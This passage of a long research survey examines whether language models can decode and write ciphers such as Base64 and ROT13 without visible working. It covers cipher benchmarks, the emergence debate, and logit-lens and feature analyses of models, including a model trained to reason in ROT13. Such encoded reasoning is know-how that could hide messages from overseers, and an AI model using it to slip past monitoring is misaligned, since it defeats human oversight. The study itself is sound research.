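Later models with a reasoning stage are much better at rare shifts but still show some of the pattern. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering and hides that reasoning from the user. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 92 percent for the most likely sentences to 47 percent for the least likely.

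On the most likely sentences, o1 decoded a shift of 12 about as well as ROT13 but used far more reasoning tokens. On less likely sentences, it was also less accurate with the shift of 12 than with ROT13. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning reduces a model's dependence on familiar tasks and texts but may not remove it. Since o1 could write out the decoding in its hidden reasoning, the results don't show how well it could decode without writing out the steps.

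Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, extended the comparison to less familiar ciphers, again with written reasoning. They encoded 262 short texts in nine ciphers, which made 2,358 problems. The prompt gave three pairs of coded and plain text, didn't name the cipher, and told the model to think step by step. Only a perfect match counted as correct. The table gives the percentage of texts that three of the models decoded:

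| Cipher | What it does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | Shifts each letter by 13 places | 83 | 60 | 38 |
| Reverse | Writes the text backwards | 64 | 15 | 25 |
| Atbash | Swaps a with z, b with y and so on | 75 | 79 | 3 |
| Polybius | Replaces each letter with its position in a grid | 73 | 79 | 0 |
| ParityShift | Moves each letter one place forward or back, depending on whether its character number is even or odd | 58 | 12 | 1 |
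| WordShift | Moves the first three letters of a word to its end | 39 | 30 | 8 |
| SwapPairs | Swaps neighbouring characters | 7 | 32 | 2 |
| DualAvgCode | Replaces most letters with their two neighbours in the alphabet | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Vigenère | Changes the shift from letter to letter, following a keyword | 2 | 7 | 1 |

GPT-4o's results are close to what we would expect from a model relying on memory. It had some success with ROT13 and reversed text and almost none with most of the other ciphers. Memory can't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 58 percent of the ParityShift texts, because Li and colleagues designed that cipher for the test. The model must have worked out much of the rule from the three examples.

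A cipher can be hard for a model even if it is well known. The Vigenère cipher is centuries old, and descriptions of it are easy to find, yet no model decoded more than about 7 percent of the texts. The same letter can have several substitutes in this cipher, so a single table of 26 letters isn't enough, and the model has to keep track of its place in the keyword. SwapPairs leaves every letter visible, and a person can soon see that "ePet" is "Pete", but Claude rarely restored a whole text. This is partly because the marking was strict. On most of the ciphers, Claude's answers were on average more than 99 percent similar to the correct text, so many of its failures must have been errors of a character or two.

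Li and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes wrote a synonym of the correct word. A synonym usually has quite different letters, so a mistake in applying the cipher wouldn't produce it. They concluded that the models decode part of a text and infer the rest from its meaning. To test this, they added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, which made guessing harder. Claude's score fell from 59 to 25 percent, and the score of o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, fell from 24 to 6 percent. These models therefore depended heavily on the text being predictable, even when they wrote out their reasoning.

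CipherBank's low scores date from early 2025, and models have since become much better at explicit work on ciphers. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) tested whether five newer models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5, could find attacks on cryptographic schemes. The models broke between 65 and 86 percent of the schemes that already had a known practical break. CipherBank's scores therefore don't show what current models can work out, although finding an attack is not implicit decoding.

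### Learning a new code from examples

A test of whether a model can use a code it can't have memorised, without writing out the decoding, needs a new code and a task with short answers. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) designed such a test around in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

Researchers replaced part of a model's vocabulary with other tokens, chosen at random from those of similar frequency. In the reversible version, each token always has the same substitute, so "apple" might replace "school" everywhere. In the irreversible version, the program picks a new random substitute every time, so the substitutions cannot be decoded. Both versions replace the same tokens and leave the rest of the text readable. The difference in accuracy therefore measures how much the model gains from the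 code being consistent.

The prompt contained coded examples with the correct labels, followed by a new coded item. Wherever possible, the researchers chose examples that contained the substituted tokens in the new item, so that the model had a chance to learn them. Two of the tasks were to judge whether a review was positive or negative. HellaSwag asks for the best of four endings to a passage, and WinoGrande asks which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. With 20 examples, the reversible code changed accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

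| Task | Vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 reviews | 50% | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 60% | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| HellaSwag | 30% | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande | 10% | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

Accuracy was on average about 3.3 points higher in the reversible code than in the irreversible one. More examples sometimes widened this gap. With 50 of them, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 82.6 percent of the Amazon reviews correctly in the reversible code and 72.5 percent in the irreversible one, a gap of 10.1 points. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the gap soon stopped growing.

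Because the substitutions were random, the gains can't come from coded text the models memorised in training. Fang and colleagues take the gains as evidence that the models learned part of the code from the prompt. They also looked for signs of decoding in the hidden states and found weak ones.

The gains on reviews may have a simpler explanation. Suppose "today" always replaces "love". A model could label a review containing "today" as positive because earlier reviews containing it mostly were, without connecting "today" with "love". The irreversible code removes both this clue and any way to decode the words, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The clue is less useful for choosing an ending in HellaSwag, where a word doesn't normally favour one answer position over another. Qwen's gain of 9.5 points on HellaSwag is therefore harder to explain this way, but the other three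 models gained little or nothing there.

Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than the 8B version with both kinds of substitution, but both models gained about the same amount from the reversible code.

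## Whether the ability emerged or was trained

People who call a language model's ability emergent may mean that nobody deliberately trained the model for it, that it appears only in models above a certain size, or that nobody could have predicted it from the simpler abilities it depends on. These claims are independent. A developer can deliberately train a model to do something that only large models can learn, and a small model can learn something nobody planned.

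The claims are easy to confuse because all three appear in the literature that made the word "emergent" popular. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define emergence by model size. (They are not the Wei and colleagues who tried Base64 prompts in 2023.) They also say that the tasks are "not explicitly included in pre-training", and they trace the idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson about wholes that can't be predicted from knowledge of their parts. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), other studies use the word simply for abilities that models were not explicitly trained to have. Hartmann ends *LLMs Understand Base64* by saying that models now surprise us with "emergent behavior", but doesn't specify a meaning.

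### What the training data contains

Much of the Base64 on the web encodes images and other files rather than English text. *Faster Base64 Encoding and Decoding Using AVX2 Instructions* (2017) estimates that people load billions of pages containing Base64 every day, and says developers use it to embed images and fonts in web pages and to send binary data between programs. A GIF image in Base64 usually starts with `R0lGODlh`, which decodes to "GIF89a", the name of the format, and the rest decodes to data about colours and pixels. Strings like this can teach a model what Base64 looks like and how common files begin, but little about how to decode English sentences.

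Some developers try to remove Base64 from their training data. The makers of StarCoder 2, an open model for programming, searched code files for unbroken runs of at least 64 Base64 characters and discarded a file if one run exceeded 1,024 characters or if the runs made up more than half of the file, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). *OpenCoder* (2024), on another programming model, gives Base64 data as an example of "meaningless content" that its filters target. These developers were clearly not trying to teach Base64 during pretraining. But StarCoder 2's filter would keep the most instructive examples. Ng's question is exactly 64 characters long in Base64, just long enough to count as a run, and a file that quoted it once in a longer explanation would stay in the data.

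Researchers have counted examples of a few simple codes in open collections of text. McCoy and colleagues searched the Pile, as a stand-in for the training data of OpenAI's models, for mentions of Pig Latin. This children's code moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", but people disagree about what to add to a word that begins with a vowel. They found 68 cases of "way", 46 of "ay", 26 of "yay" and 8 of "hay". GPT-4's accuracy at writing these four versions ranged from 23 to 42 percent and was higher for the more common ones. A developer who set out to teach Pig Latin would have little reason to match how common each version is online, so the ability probably came from examples that happened to be there.

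No one seems to have counted how often encoded questions are followed by encoded answers in training data. Such a count would be feasible, since *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports exact counts for ten open collections, the largest with 2.7 trillion tokens. A program could look for runs of Base64, decode them, keep those that contain English questions and check whether an encoded answer follows. Even less information is available about instruction training, and developers of the leading closed models don't appear to have said whether theirs includes encoded prompts.

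Tests of a closed model released in 2026 can't settle whether its developers deliberately trained the ability. They may have trained it on coded conversations, and outsiders can't inspect the data. Even if they did not, its pretraining data may include earlier experiments that are now on the web. Hartmann's post prints encoded questions, and Carlini published both the Washington question and the models' replies. The tests from 2023 are better evidence because models had fewer such examples to learn from then.

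Obscure codes are also better evidence that the ability emerged. A developer might have deliberately trained a model on Base64 because it is common, but is unlikely to have done so for Erziev's encodings, which include Byzantine musical symbols. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still understood a bare instruction in hundreds of these encodings, so some ability to read codes arises without anyone planning it.

An experimenter could test this on a model with fully public training data by removing every encoded question from the data, retraining the model and checking whether it still gave correct answers. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for other tasks. They added newly invented tasks to a public collection of text at known frequencies, and pretrained models of the open OLMo family on it. The same could be done with a newly invented cipher. The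 pretraining text would include coded sentences but no coded questions, and the instruction training would be entirely in plain English. If the model then answered a coded question, it would have gained that ability without anyone intending to train it.

### Hartmann's compression argument

*LLMs Understand Base64* compares learning to compression to explain how a model could learn the code on its own. Someone storing every book ever written, along with its published translations, could save space by keeping only the originals and learning to translate, although the results would not match the published translations word for word. Base64 suits this approach even better because its rule reproduces the encoded text exactly, so a model that knows the rule does not have to store both the plain and encoded versions.

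The possible saving is easy to estimate. In training, a model pays a penalty for each token it fails to predict, and this penalty can be measured in bits. Picking one of 64 equally likely characters costs six bits. If a tutorial prints Ng's question and then its 64-character code, a model that knows nothing about Base64 pays up to 384 bits for the code, and a model that has mastered the rule pays almost nothing. Learning the rule uses up part of the model's limited capacity, but only once. On this account, the rule is worth learning when

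number of coded passages × bits saved on each > cost of the rule

Training data doesn't have to include the plain text for a model to learn a code. In a long passage of coded English, a model that can decode the earlier characters can predict the next ones about as well as it predicts ordinary English. With a coded image, knowing the rule improves prediction much less, because the decoded pixels are themselves hard to predict.

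Compression may still explain why GPT-4 could undo a shift of three but not a shift of two, even though one rule covers all 25 shifts. Compression favours a rule only when it saves more space on the training text than the rule itself takes up, and shifts of two are rare in that text. Three tables of 26 letters may well have taken up less space in GPT-4 than a general procedure for counting through the alphabet. The rules a model learns may therefore be much narrower than the rule a person would learn. The pattern persisted in GPT-4o. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025), GPT-4o had to convert English words into or out of shift ciphers and output only the result. It was completely right 64 percent of the time with a shift of three, 11 percent with a shift of six and 4 percent with a shift of nine.

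The argument may also help explain a result that puzzled McCoy and colleagues. GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with ROT13, although ROT13 was by far the most common in the text they searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data had a different mixture of documents, noting that ROT13 appears mostly on forums, while the other two shifts appear mostly in explanations of ciphers. These explanations usually include the plain text beside the code, whereas forum posts that use ROT13 to hide spoilers do not. Each explanation would then save the model more bits and show it more clearly how the cipher works.

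A harder problem for Hartmann is that training won't necessarily find an economical solution. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and a partly learned rule may predict no better than a few memorised strings. Small models have the least room for storing examples, so a rule should help them most, yet on *Base64Bench* they are the ones that seem to rely on memory. They may not have room for the rule either. Even the best models still make mistakes with random strings, so their decoding isn't the perfect reconstruction that Hartmann describes.

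### Why a model answers instead of translating

Compression could explain why a model can read Base64, but not why it answers the question. Hartmann guesses that helpfulness training carries over from ordinary languages. If so, a model that has had only pretraining should rarely answer an encoded question, but should start to do so after instruction training in plain language alone. Anyone could test this with an open model whose pretrained and instruction-trained versions are both available, provided its instruction data is also public.

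Wei and colleagues review several studies showing that models trained on some tasks, phrased as instructions, can then follow instructions for unfamiliar tasks. In one of these studies, the training worsened the performance of models with 8 billion weights or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion, but another group soon got the improvement in smaller models of a different design.

A chat model can answer a French question without being told to translate it, but in Erziev's experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood far more of the coded instructions when the word "decipher" came before them. If the tendency to answer carries over to codes, it does so only when the model recognises that there is something to answer.

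### Does the ability appear only in large models?

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if large models have it and smaller ones lack it. As model size increases, accuracy stays near the level of guessing and then rises steeply. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until it reached 13 billion weights. They found similar jumps for two tasks that resemble decoding: converting words from the phonetic alphabet into ordinary spelling, and unscrambling words.

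Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring creates most of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and an answer counts only if all *L* tokens are correct, then

accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ

A steady improvement in *p* can look like the sudden arrival of a new ability, especially if *L* is large. The same formula works for Base64 if *p* is the probability of converting one block of three bytes correctly. The reply about Paris has 11 blocks, and the strings of about 130 random characters in *Base64Bench* have 44:

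| Blocks converted correctly | Average errors in 44 blocks | 11-block texts with no error | 44-block texts with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 | 0.05% | practically none |
| 80% | 8.8 | 9% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 4.4 | 31% | 1% |
| 95% | 2.2 | 57% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 90% | 64% |

A model whose accuracy per block improves from 50 to 90 percent has learned most of the code, but its score on the longer strings barely changes. As its accuracy improves from 90 to 99 percent, that score jumps from about 1 to 64 percent. The score on the shorter text rises earlier and more gradually, so the point at which the ability seems to appear depends partly on the length of the test string. The number of strings also matters. A model with 90 percent accuracy per block has about a 60 percent chance of failing all 50 of the longer strings, and an experimenter might then conclude that it can't read Base64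 at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this effect in real data. The jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic scores disappeared when they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods that give either full marks or nothing.

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2022 that exact scoring can hide gradual progress. They showed that on six tasks the models' predictions were improving while their scores were still about what guessing would produce. But they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, which also occur in classification tasks, where the model picks a single answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. When they instead scored Google's LaMDA models on the probability given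 to each option, the jumps also disappeared.

The study by Musawi and Lu applies both kinds of scoring to a cipher. These are the results for English words with a shift of three, again with no written working:

| Model | Completely correct | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 12% |

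The two Llama models look equally incapable when scored on complete answers, but the larger one makes fewer errors, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. Even so, answers with an error rate of 78 percent are not close to correct, since an unrelated English phrase would also share some letters with the right answer. Two model sizes per family are also too few to show whether the improvement is smooth.

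Later work suggests that not every jump in ability is an effect of scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two multiple-choice tests during training. Performance began to rise only after the models' general prediction error fell below a certain point, whether it was measured by correct answers or by the probabilities the models assigned to the answers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Implicit decoding might also require a minimum number, because the network has to read the code, find the answer and start writing it within a fixed number of layers. Nobody has shown what that minimum would be.

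Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both sides. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in random factors such as their starting weights, and tested them on adding numbers longer than any in their training. At many sizes, some models learned to do it and others failed, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. The proportion of successful models grew gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump.

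Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, saw such jumps within single training runs. They studied ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, an open family of models with copies saved at many points in training. When the models had to continue a repeated series of numbers, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply, at a different time in each run. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, and some of the small ones never did. The jump came when the model learned to attend to the right earlier positions. Copying those attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump let it do most of what the later version did. Reading Base64 also requires attention to a few particular characters, so that ability might appear just as abruptly, but the researchers did not test this.

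Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for why size would matter for an uncommon skill. Their small models could learn each task when trained on it alone. When tasks were mixed, the small models briefly learned a rare one, then lost it as training on common tasks overwrote the changes. Larger models had enough capacity for both. Among the OLMo models, which had from 4 million to 4 billion weights, only the larger ones learned tasks that were both rare and complex. Coded English fits this description because it is rare in web text and fairly complex to read. If this explanation is right, a small model can't read Base64 because training on more common tasks overwrites what it learns, and it might learn quickly if trained on Base64 alone.

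The general dispute is still open, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presented it as contested in October 2026. For encoded questions, there is good evidence that larger models do better, but weak evidence that the ability begins suddenly at a particular size. *Base64Bench* compares models from different companies, with different training data and often undisclosed sizes. Almost all of their scores also rise considerably when near misses count as correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking any claimed jump with a continuous score, separate results for easy and hard items, and varied prompts. A convincing test for codes would also need one family of models at many sizes, with several training runs at each size.

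*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on one measure and grows smoothly on another. For codes, the answer depends on the task. A model can understand a question even if it misreads a letter or two, so accuracy per block is the better measure of reading. But a converted access key with four wrong blocks is useless, so for that task the jump from 1 to 64 percent is real.

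### Could the separate abilities predict the whole?

To answer an encoded question in the same code, a model must read the code, treat the message as a request, recall the answer and encode it. Multiplying the success rates of these four steps gives a rough prediction of the model's score on the whole task. A score well above every plausible prediction would suggest that the separate steps don't fully explain the ability. No published experiment seems to measure all four steps and the complete task with the same model and questions.

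In 2023, Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts" in larger models. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise describes some supposedly emergent abilities as combinations of memory, knowledge of language and the ability to infer a task from examples.

A model can apparently have all the skills needed to answer an encoded question and still fail to combine them within one forward pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku converted common phrases to Base64 well in *Base64Bench*, and it could surely answer a plain-text question about when Washington was born, but it failed Carlini's question in all five attempts. If it had even a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt, it would fail all five only about 3 percent of the time. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single question.

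Pretraining can in principle teach a model to connect decoding, recall and encoding. If an encyclopedia article in Base64 has just reached "The capital of France is", a model predicting the next characters has to decode the text, recall Paris and begin encoding it, all without writing out the steps. Any coded English in the training text rewards doing all these steps together, so the model need not learn them separately and then combine them by luck. Only the habit of treating a coded message as a request would have to come from elsewhere.

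Surprise at the ability is weak evidence that nobody could have predicted it. In October 2025, more than two years after the first published tests, the developer of *Base64Bench* was surprised that models could write Base64 unaided. Someone who knew in 2023 that models could convert Base64 and answer questions in dozens of languages might well have guessed that they could answer a question in Base64, though not how reliably.

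The model that Fang and Marks taught to reason in ROT13 is a useful contrast because its training is known. They trained it on reasoning converted to ROT13 for about 25 hours on five graphics processors, changing only a small set of added weights. This ability was the goal of the training, so it was not emergent in the sense of being unintended.

Fang and Marks trained the model to write in ROT13, but its knowledge of astronauts and states must have come largely from its earlier training in plain text. One test question asked for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California, reasoning in ROT13. Across 50 questions of this kind, its coded reasoning named the right person 73.5 percent of the time and the right state 83.7 percent of the time. A model that had learned ROT13 from forums and tutorials could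 give the same replies, and an outsider without access to the training data could not tell the two models apart.

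## What happens inside the network when a code is read or written

A model answering a Base64 question in Base64 can spread out the work of decoding the question, finding the answer and encoding it, so it need not do all three in a single forward pass. The layers run at every token position in the question, so they can decode each stretch of code at or near its own position, and attention passes the results to later positions. The model then runs further passes as it writes the reply, one for each token.

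In the Paris reply, the model doesn't need the city until the ninth group. But it can't fill the first eight, from `VGhl` ("The") onwards, by copying. "Capital" and "France" also occur in the question, but their coded forms there have no group in common with those in the reply:

| Word | In the question | In the reply |
|---|---|---|
| capital | `Y2FwaXRhbCBv` ("capital o") | `IGNhcGl0YWwg` (" capital ") |
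| France | `ZiBGcmFuY2U/` ("f France?") | `RnJhbmNl` ("France") |

Even to repeat the question's own words, the model has to read them in one form and write them in another.

Spreading the work over many positions doesn't let the model do more steps in sequence. At layer 10, a position can use only what earlier positions had worked out by layer 9. If the model doesn't decode "France" until layer 20, only later layers can use the word, at any position. A result can return to the first layer only as a token the model has written, and an opening token such as `VGhl` ("The") carries very little information. A model that must reply with only `UGFyaXM=` ("Paris") has no such opening token to use.

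*Byte Language Models* (2026) found signs that a model can gather small pieces into larger units at a few positions. The model it studied reads raw bytes, without a tokenizer. When it copied a string, attention in its middle layers concentrated on a few positions in the source and returned to the same ones for several bytes in a row. The hidden states at those positions apparently summarised the bytes around them. Copying is easier than decoding, but decoding a long run of Base64 requires the same kind of grouping.

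### The logit lens

To find out which layers do what, researchers often use the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens applies the model's output step, normally used only after the last layer, to the hidden state after an earlier one, as if the remaining layers did nothing. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) gives the formula for the scores, and one more step turns them into probabilities:

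probabilities = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*))

Here *h* is the hidden state, and "norm" rescales it to a standard size. The matrix *W* is the model's own output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In an illustration in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the word "CAT" appears in a middle layer.

The method assumes that all layers represent words in the way the last layer does. Early layers don't, so their readings are usually unintelligible. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens:

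probabilities = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

Each layer has its own matrix *J*, which describes how a small change in that layer's hidden state affects the final hidden states at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. If *J* left *h* unchanged, the formula would be the same as the logit lens. Even with this correction, the readings from roughly the first third of the layers are noisy, and the basic version can identify only single tokens. Both limits matter for codes, because a model probably starts reading a code in its early layers and a half-decoded word may not match any token.

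*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes further variants. The tuned lens learns a separate translation from each layer to the last one, and the future lens tests whether a hidden state already contains information about later tokens. The future lens could show whether a model already represents Paris while it is still writing `VGhl`, but nobody seems to have tried it on a coded reply.

### From an English word to coded characters

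Gross, Kaya and colleagues, in *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2025), used the logit lens to follow models as they wrote words in code, using 15 common words, such as "water" and "machine", and ten ciphers. In the translation task, the prompt gave an English word and asked for it in a cipher. In the reverse-dictionary task, the prompt gave a short definition, and the model had to find the word and write it in the cipher. The second task is closer to answering in code because the word never appears in the prompt, though the question is still in plain English.

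With 15 words and two tasks, each model received 30 prompts per cipher. Every prompt contained two or three worked examples, and only an exact match counted. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 30:

| Cipher | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Caesar (shift of three) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Atbash | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Vigenère | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
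| Leetspeak | 12 | 24 | 13 | 30 |
| Pig Latin | 6 | 13 | 8 | 29 |
| Rail Fence | 2 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Morse code | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Base64 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 30 |

(Leetspeak replaces some letters with digits that look like them. Rail Fence writes the letters in a zigzag over two rows and then reads off each row.)

GPT-5 made one mistake in 300 prompts. Qwen got 66 right, Gemma 53 and Llama 20. Some of the zeros include near misses, since Llama and Gemma were often wrong by only a character or two. The comparison with GPT-5 may also be unfair, because Gross and colleagues told the models not to think, but an instruction in a prompt doesn't switch off hidden reasoning.

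They then applied the logit lens to the three open models, using only prompts that a model had answered correctly, which left no examples of Llama writing Base64 or ROT13. The most detailed account is of Llama turning "water" into the Leetspeak "w4t3r". The English word appears around layers 22 to 24 of 32. At about layer 28 it starts to break up, and the top candidate for the first token shrinks from "wat" to "wa" to "w". For the next token, the candidate "ate" is replaced by "4". The change from letters to code characters happens only in the last two layers.

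The other two models went through similar stages:

| Model | Layers in total | English word appears | Word breaks up | Code appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 22–24 | 28 | 31–32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 32 | 34–35 | 35–36 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Leetspeak | 42 | 33 | not reported | 40 |

Gemma's figures come from the reverse-dictionary task, which makes them more informative than the "water" example. In the translation task the English word is already in the prompt, so its appearance in a middle layer may be little more than copying. In the reverse-dictionary task the model has to come up with the word from its definition. (One passage in the study describes this task as turning a coded word into English, which contradicts the prompts it prints.)

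When the models did translate a coded word into English, the lens showed the whole word at once, with no sign of letter-by-letter decoding. This is partly because all 15 words are single tokens, which the lens could easily display whole. It would have had trouble displaying a partly decoded word.

Leetspeak is also a very mild code, since "w4t3r" keeps three of the five letters. The model that Fang and Marks trained to reason in ROT13 is a stronger test, because ROT13 changes every letter. They used the logit lens to measure the probability of the matching English word whenever the model was partway through a coded word. This probability peaked at about layer 58 of 80. When the model worked out where the US president of 1905 was born, the logit lens output at layer 40 was mostly unintelligible, with a few clear words such as "Roosevelt". At layer 60, much of the reasoning was legible in English.

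Training did not change the model's output step, so the lens used the original model's matrix. But Fang and Marks warn that their method may have favoured this result. Training changed few weights and used text converted directly from the original model's English reasoning, so the easiest solution may have been to leave the English processing unchanged and add a conversion at the end. A model that learned ROT13 in pretraining could have found a different solution.

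### Pushing a model towards a cipher

Gross and colleagues also tried to make models write in a cipher without asking them to. They recorded the hidden states for pairs of texts, one in ROT13 and one in plain English, and computed the difference, called a steering vector. They then added this vector to the hidden states at layers 7 to 14 while the model wrote. If the vector isolated the cipher, the model should have switched to ROT13.

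Llama 3.1 8B often switched to another human language instead, such as Swahili, Welsh, Somali or Greek, and at a higher strength Lithuanian or Yiddish. The average hidden states for ciphers were also close to those for some less common languages. Vectors made from shifts of seven and 21 didn't reliably produce those shifts either. A smaller Llama model wrote mostly ROT13 with either vector when it had to supply or translate a word.

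These vectors therefore seem to represent something broader than a particular shift, perhaps "text that isn't ordinary English", and the model then produces whatever unusual writing it has learned best. The evidence is rough because GPT-4o identified the languages, and some replies named a language without being written in it. The method also failed on Qwen and Gemma, where weak vectors had no clear effect and strong ones produced mostly random text.

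### When no English word appears

Gemma did not follow the pattern when it encoded an English word in Base64. The first two characters of the code appeared, but the lens showed neither the word nor any part of it at any layer.

The model may really have skipped that step. "Water" in Base64 is `d2F0ZXI=`, and the opening `d2` depends only on the "w" and the first four bits of the "a". If the prompt contains the English word, attention can retrieve its first letters from there and a small table can map that pair to `d2`, so no layer at the final position needs to represent the whole word. Gemma might also have memorised the coded forms of common words, which could explain why it got 16 of the 30 Base64 prompts right and none of the ROT13 ones, even though ROT13 has the simpler rule.

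However, the lens may have missed the word. It reads one position at a time and detects only what the output step would turn into a token. The information could be at an earlier position, where the word appears in the prompt, or in a form that the output step ignores. Gross and colleagues also note that Gemma gave tokens high probabilities in both early and late layers regardless of the token, so the lens may suit this model poorly. Failing to find the word therefore doesn't prove that the model went straight from meaning to code.

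Even if a reading finds "water" in layer 23, the word might be a by-product, and the later layers might build the code from something else. An experimenter could test this by replacing the hidden state for "water" with the one for "table" partway through the run. If the reply changed to the code for "table", the later layers must have used the replacement.

### Invented substitutions

*ICL CIPHERS*, which replaced ordinary words with random others, also examines the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. The reversible code slightly improved accuracy, and Fang and colleagues wanted to know whether the hidden states showed the model learning the substitutions.

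They chose 30 frequent words from the Amazon reviews and gave each a fixed substitute. For each word, they built a prompt from 15 reviews that contained it. They then applied the logit lens one position before each substituted word and compared the ranks of the two candidates, with rank 1 the most probable:

rank difference = rank of the original word − rank of its substitute

Suppose a code replaces "love" with "today", and the model has read only the "I" in "I today this phone". Subtract the likelihood it assigns to "love" as the next word from the likelihood it assigns to "today". The result is negative if "love" is more likely, as it is in plain English, and positive if "today" is. In the deeper layers, the difference went from negative to positive as the substitutions accumulated, but the irreversible version showed no trend.

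Fang and colleagues call the trends "promising, albeit weak". They also tried Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a new prompt and has the model put it into words, but this did not work.

The test also measured encoding rather than decoding. It shows that the model came to predict "today" where English would have "love". To decode the text, the model would have to recover "love" from "today". Repetition is also a simpler explanation for the prediction, because the reversible version of the prompt keeps repeating "today", and language models readily predict words that have already occurred several times in similar places. The irreversible version removes this repetition along with the code. A better test would check whether "love" becomes easier to detect in the hidden state at "today" as the examples accumulate.

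### Base64 features

Most of the evidence so far is about writing in code. One of the earliest findings about reading it comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a very small language model that Anthropic had built with a single layer. The model's feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately, has 512 artificial neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to split the neurons' combined activity into "features", each of which responds to something more specific.

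With 512 features to work with, this second network found a single one for Base64. With 4,096 it found three:

| Feature | Responds mainly to |
|---|---|
| A/1/2357 | Letters in Base64 strings |
| A/1/2364 | Digits in Base64 strings |
| A/1/1544 | Base64 strings that encode readable text |

With 16,384 features there were many more.

The split between letters and digits comes from the tokenizer, which merges two neighbouring digits into one token, such as the "89" in `Bq89mp`. If a token is a single digit, the next character can't be another digit, so the feature for digits does much less to raise the probability of a digit. The model learned this small regularity, which has nothing to do with what the string encodes.

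The third feature puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded strongly to `ICAgICAg`, which encodes six spaces. The strings that activated it most contained stretches that decode to readable characters, unlike the strings that most activated the other two features.

This one-layer model doesn't need to decode Base64 to distinguish encoded text from encoded random data. The byte for an English letter, digit or space always begins with a zero bit. The first character in each Base64 group of an English text therefore stands for a number below 32, so it must be an uppercase letter or one of a to f. All 16 groups of Ng's question follow this rule, while random data would break it in about half of its groups. Frequent strings such as `ICAg` are another clue. The feature is good evidence that even a tiny model learns to recognise Base64 that contains text, and this recognition could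 help trigger decoding in a larger model.

The Base64 features are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. A second model with different random starting weights had a feature that closely matched A/1/2357, with a correlation of 0.85. Anthropic had also earlier found a Base64 neuron in a model with a different design.

### Assembling words from fragments

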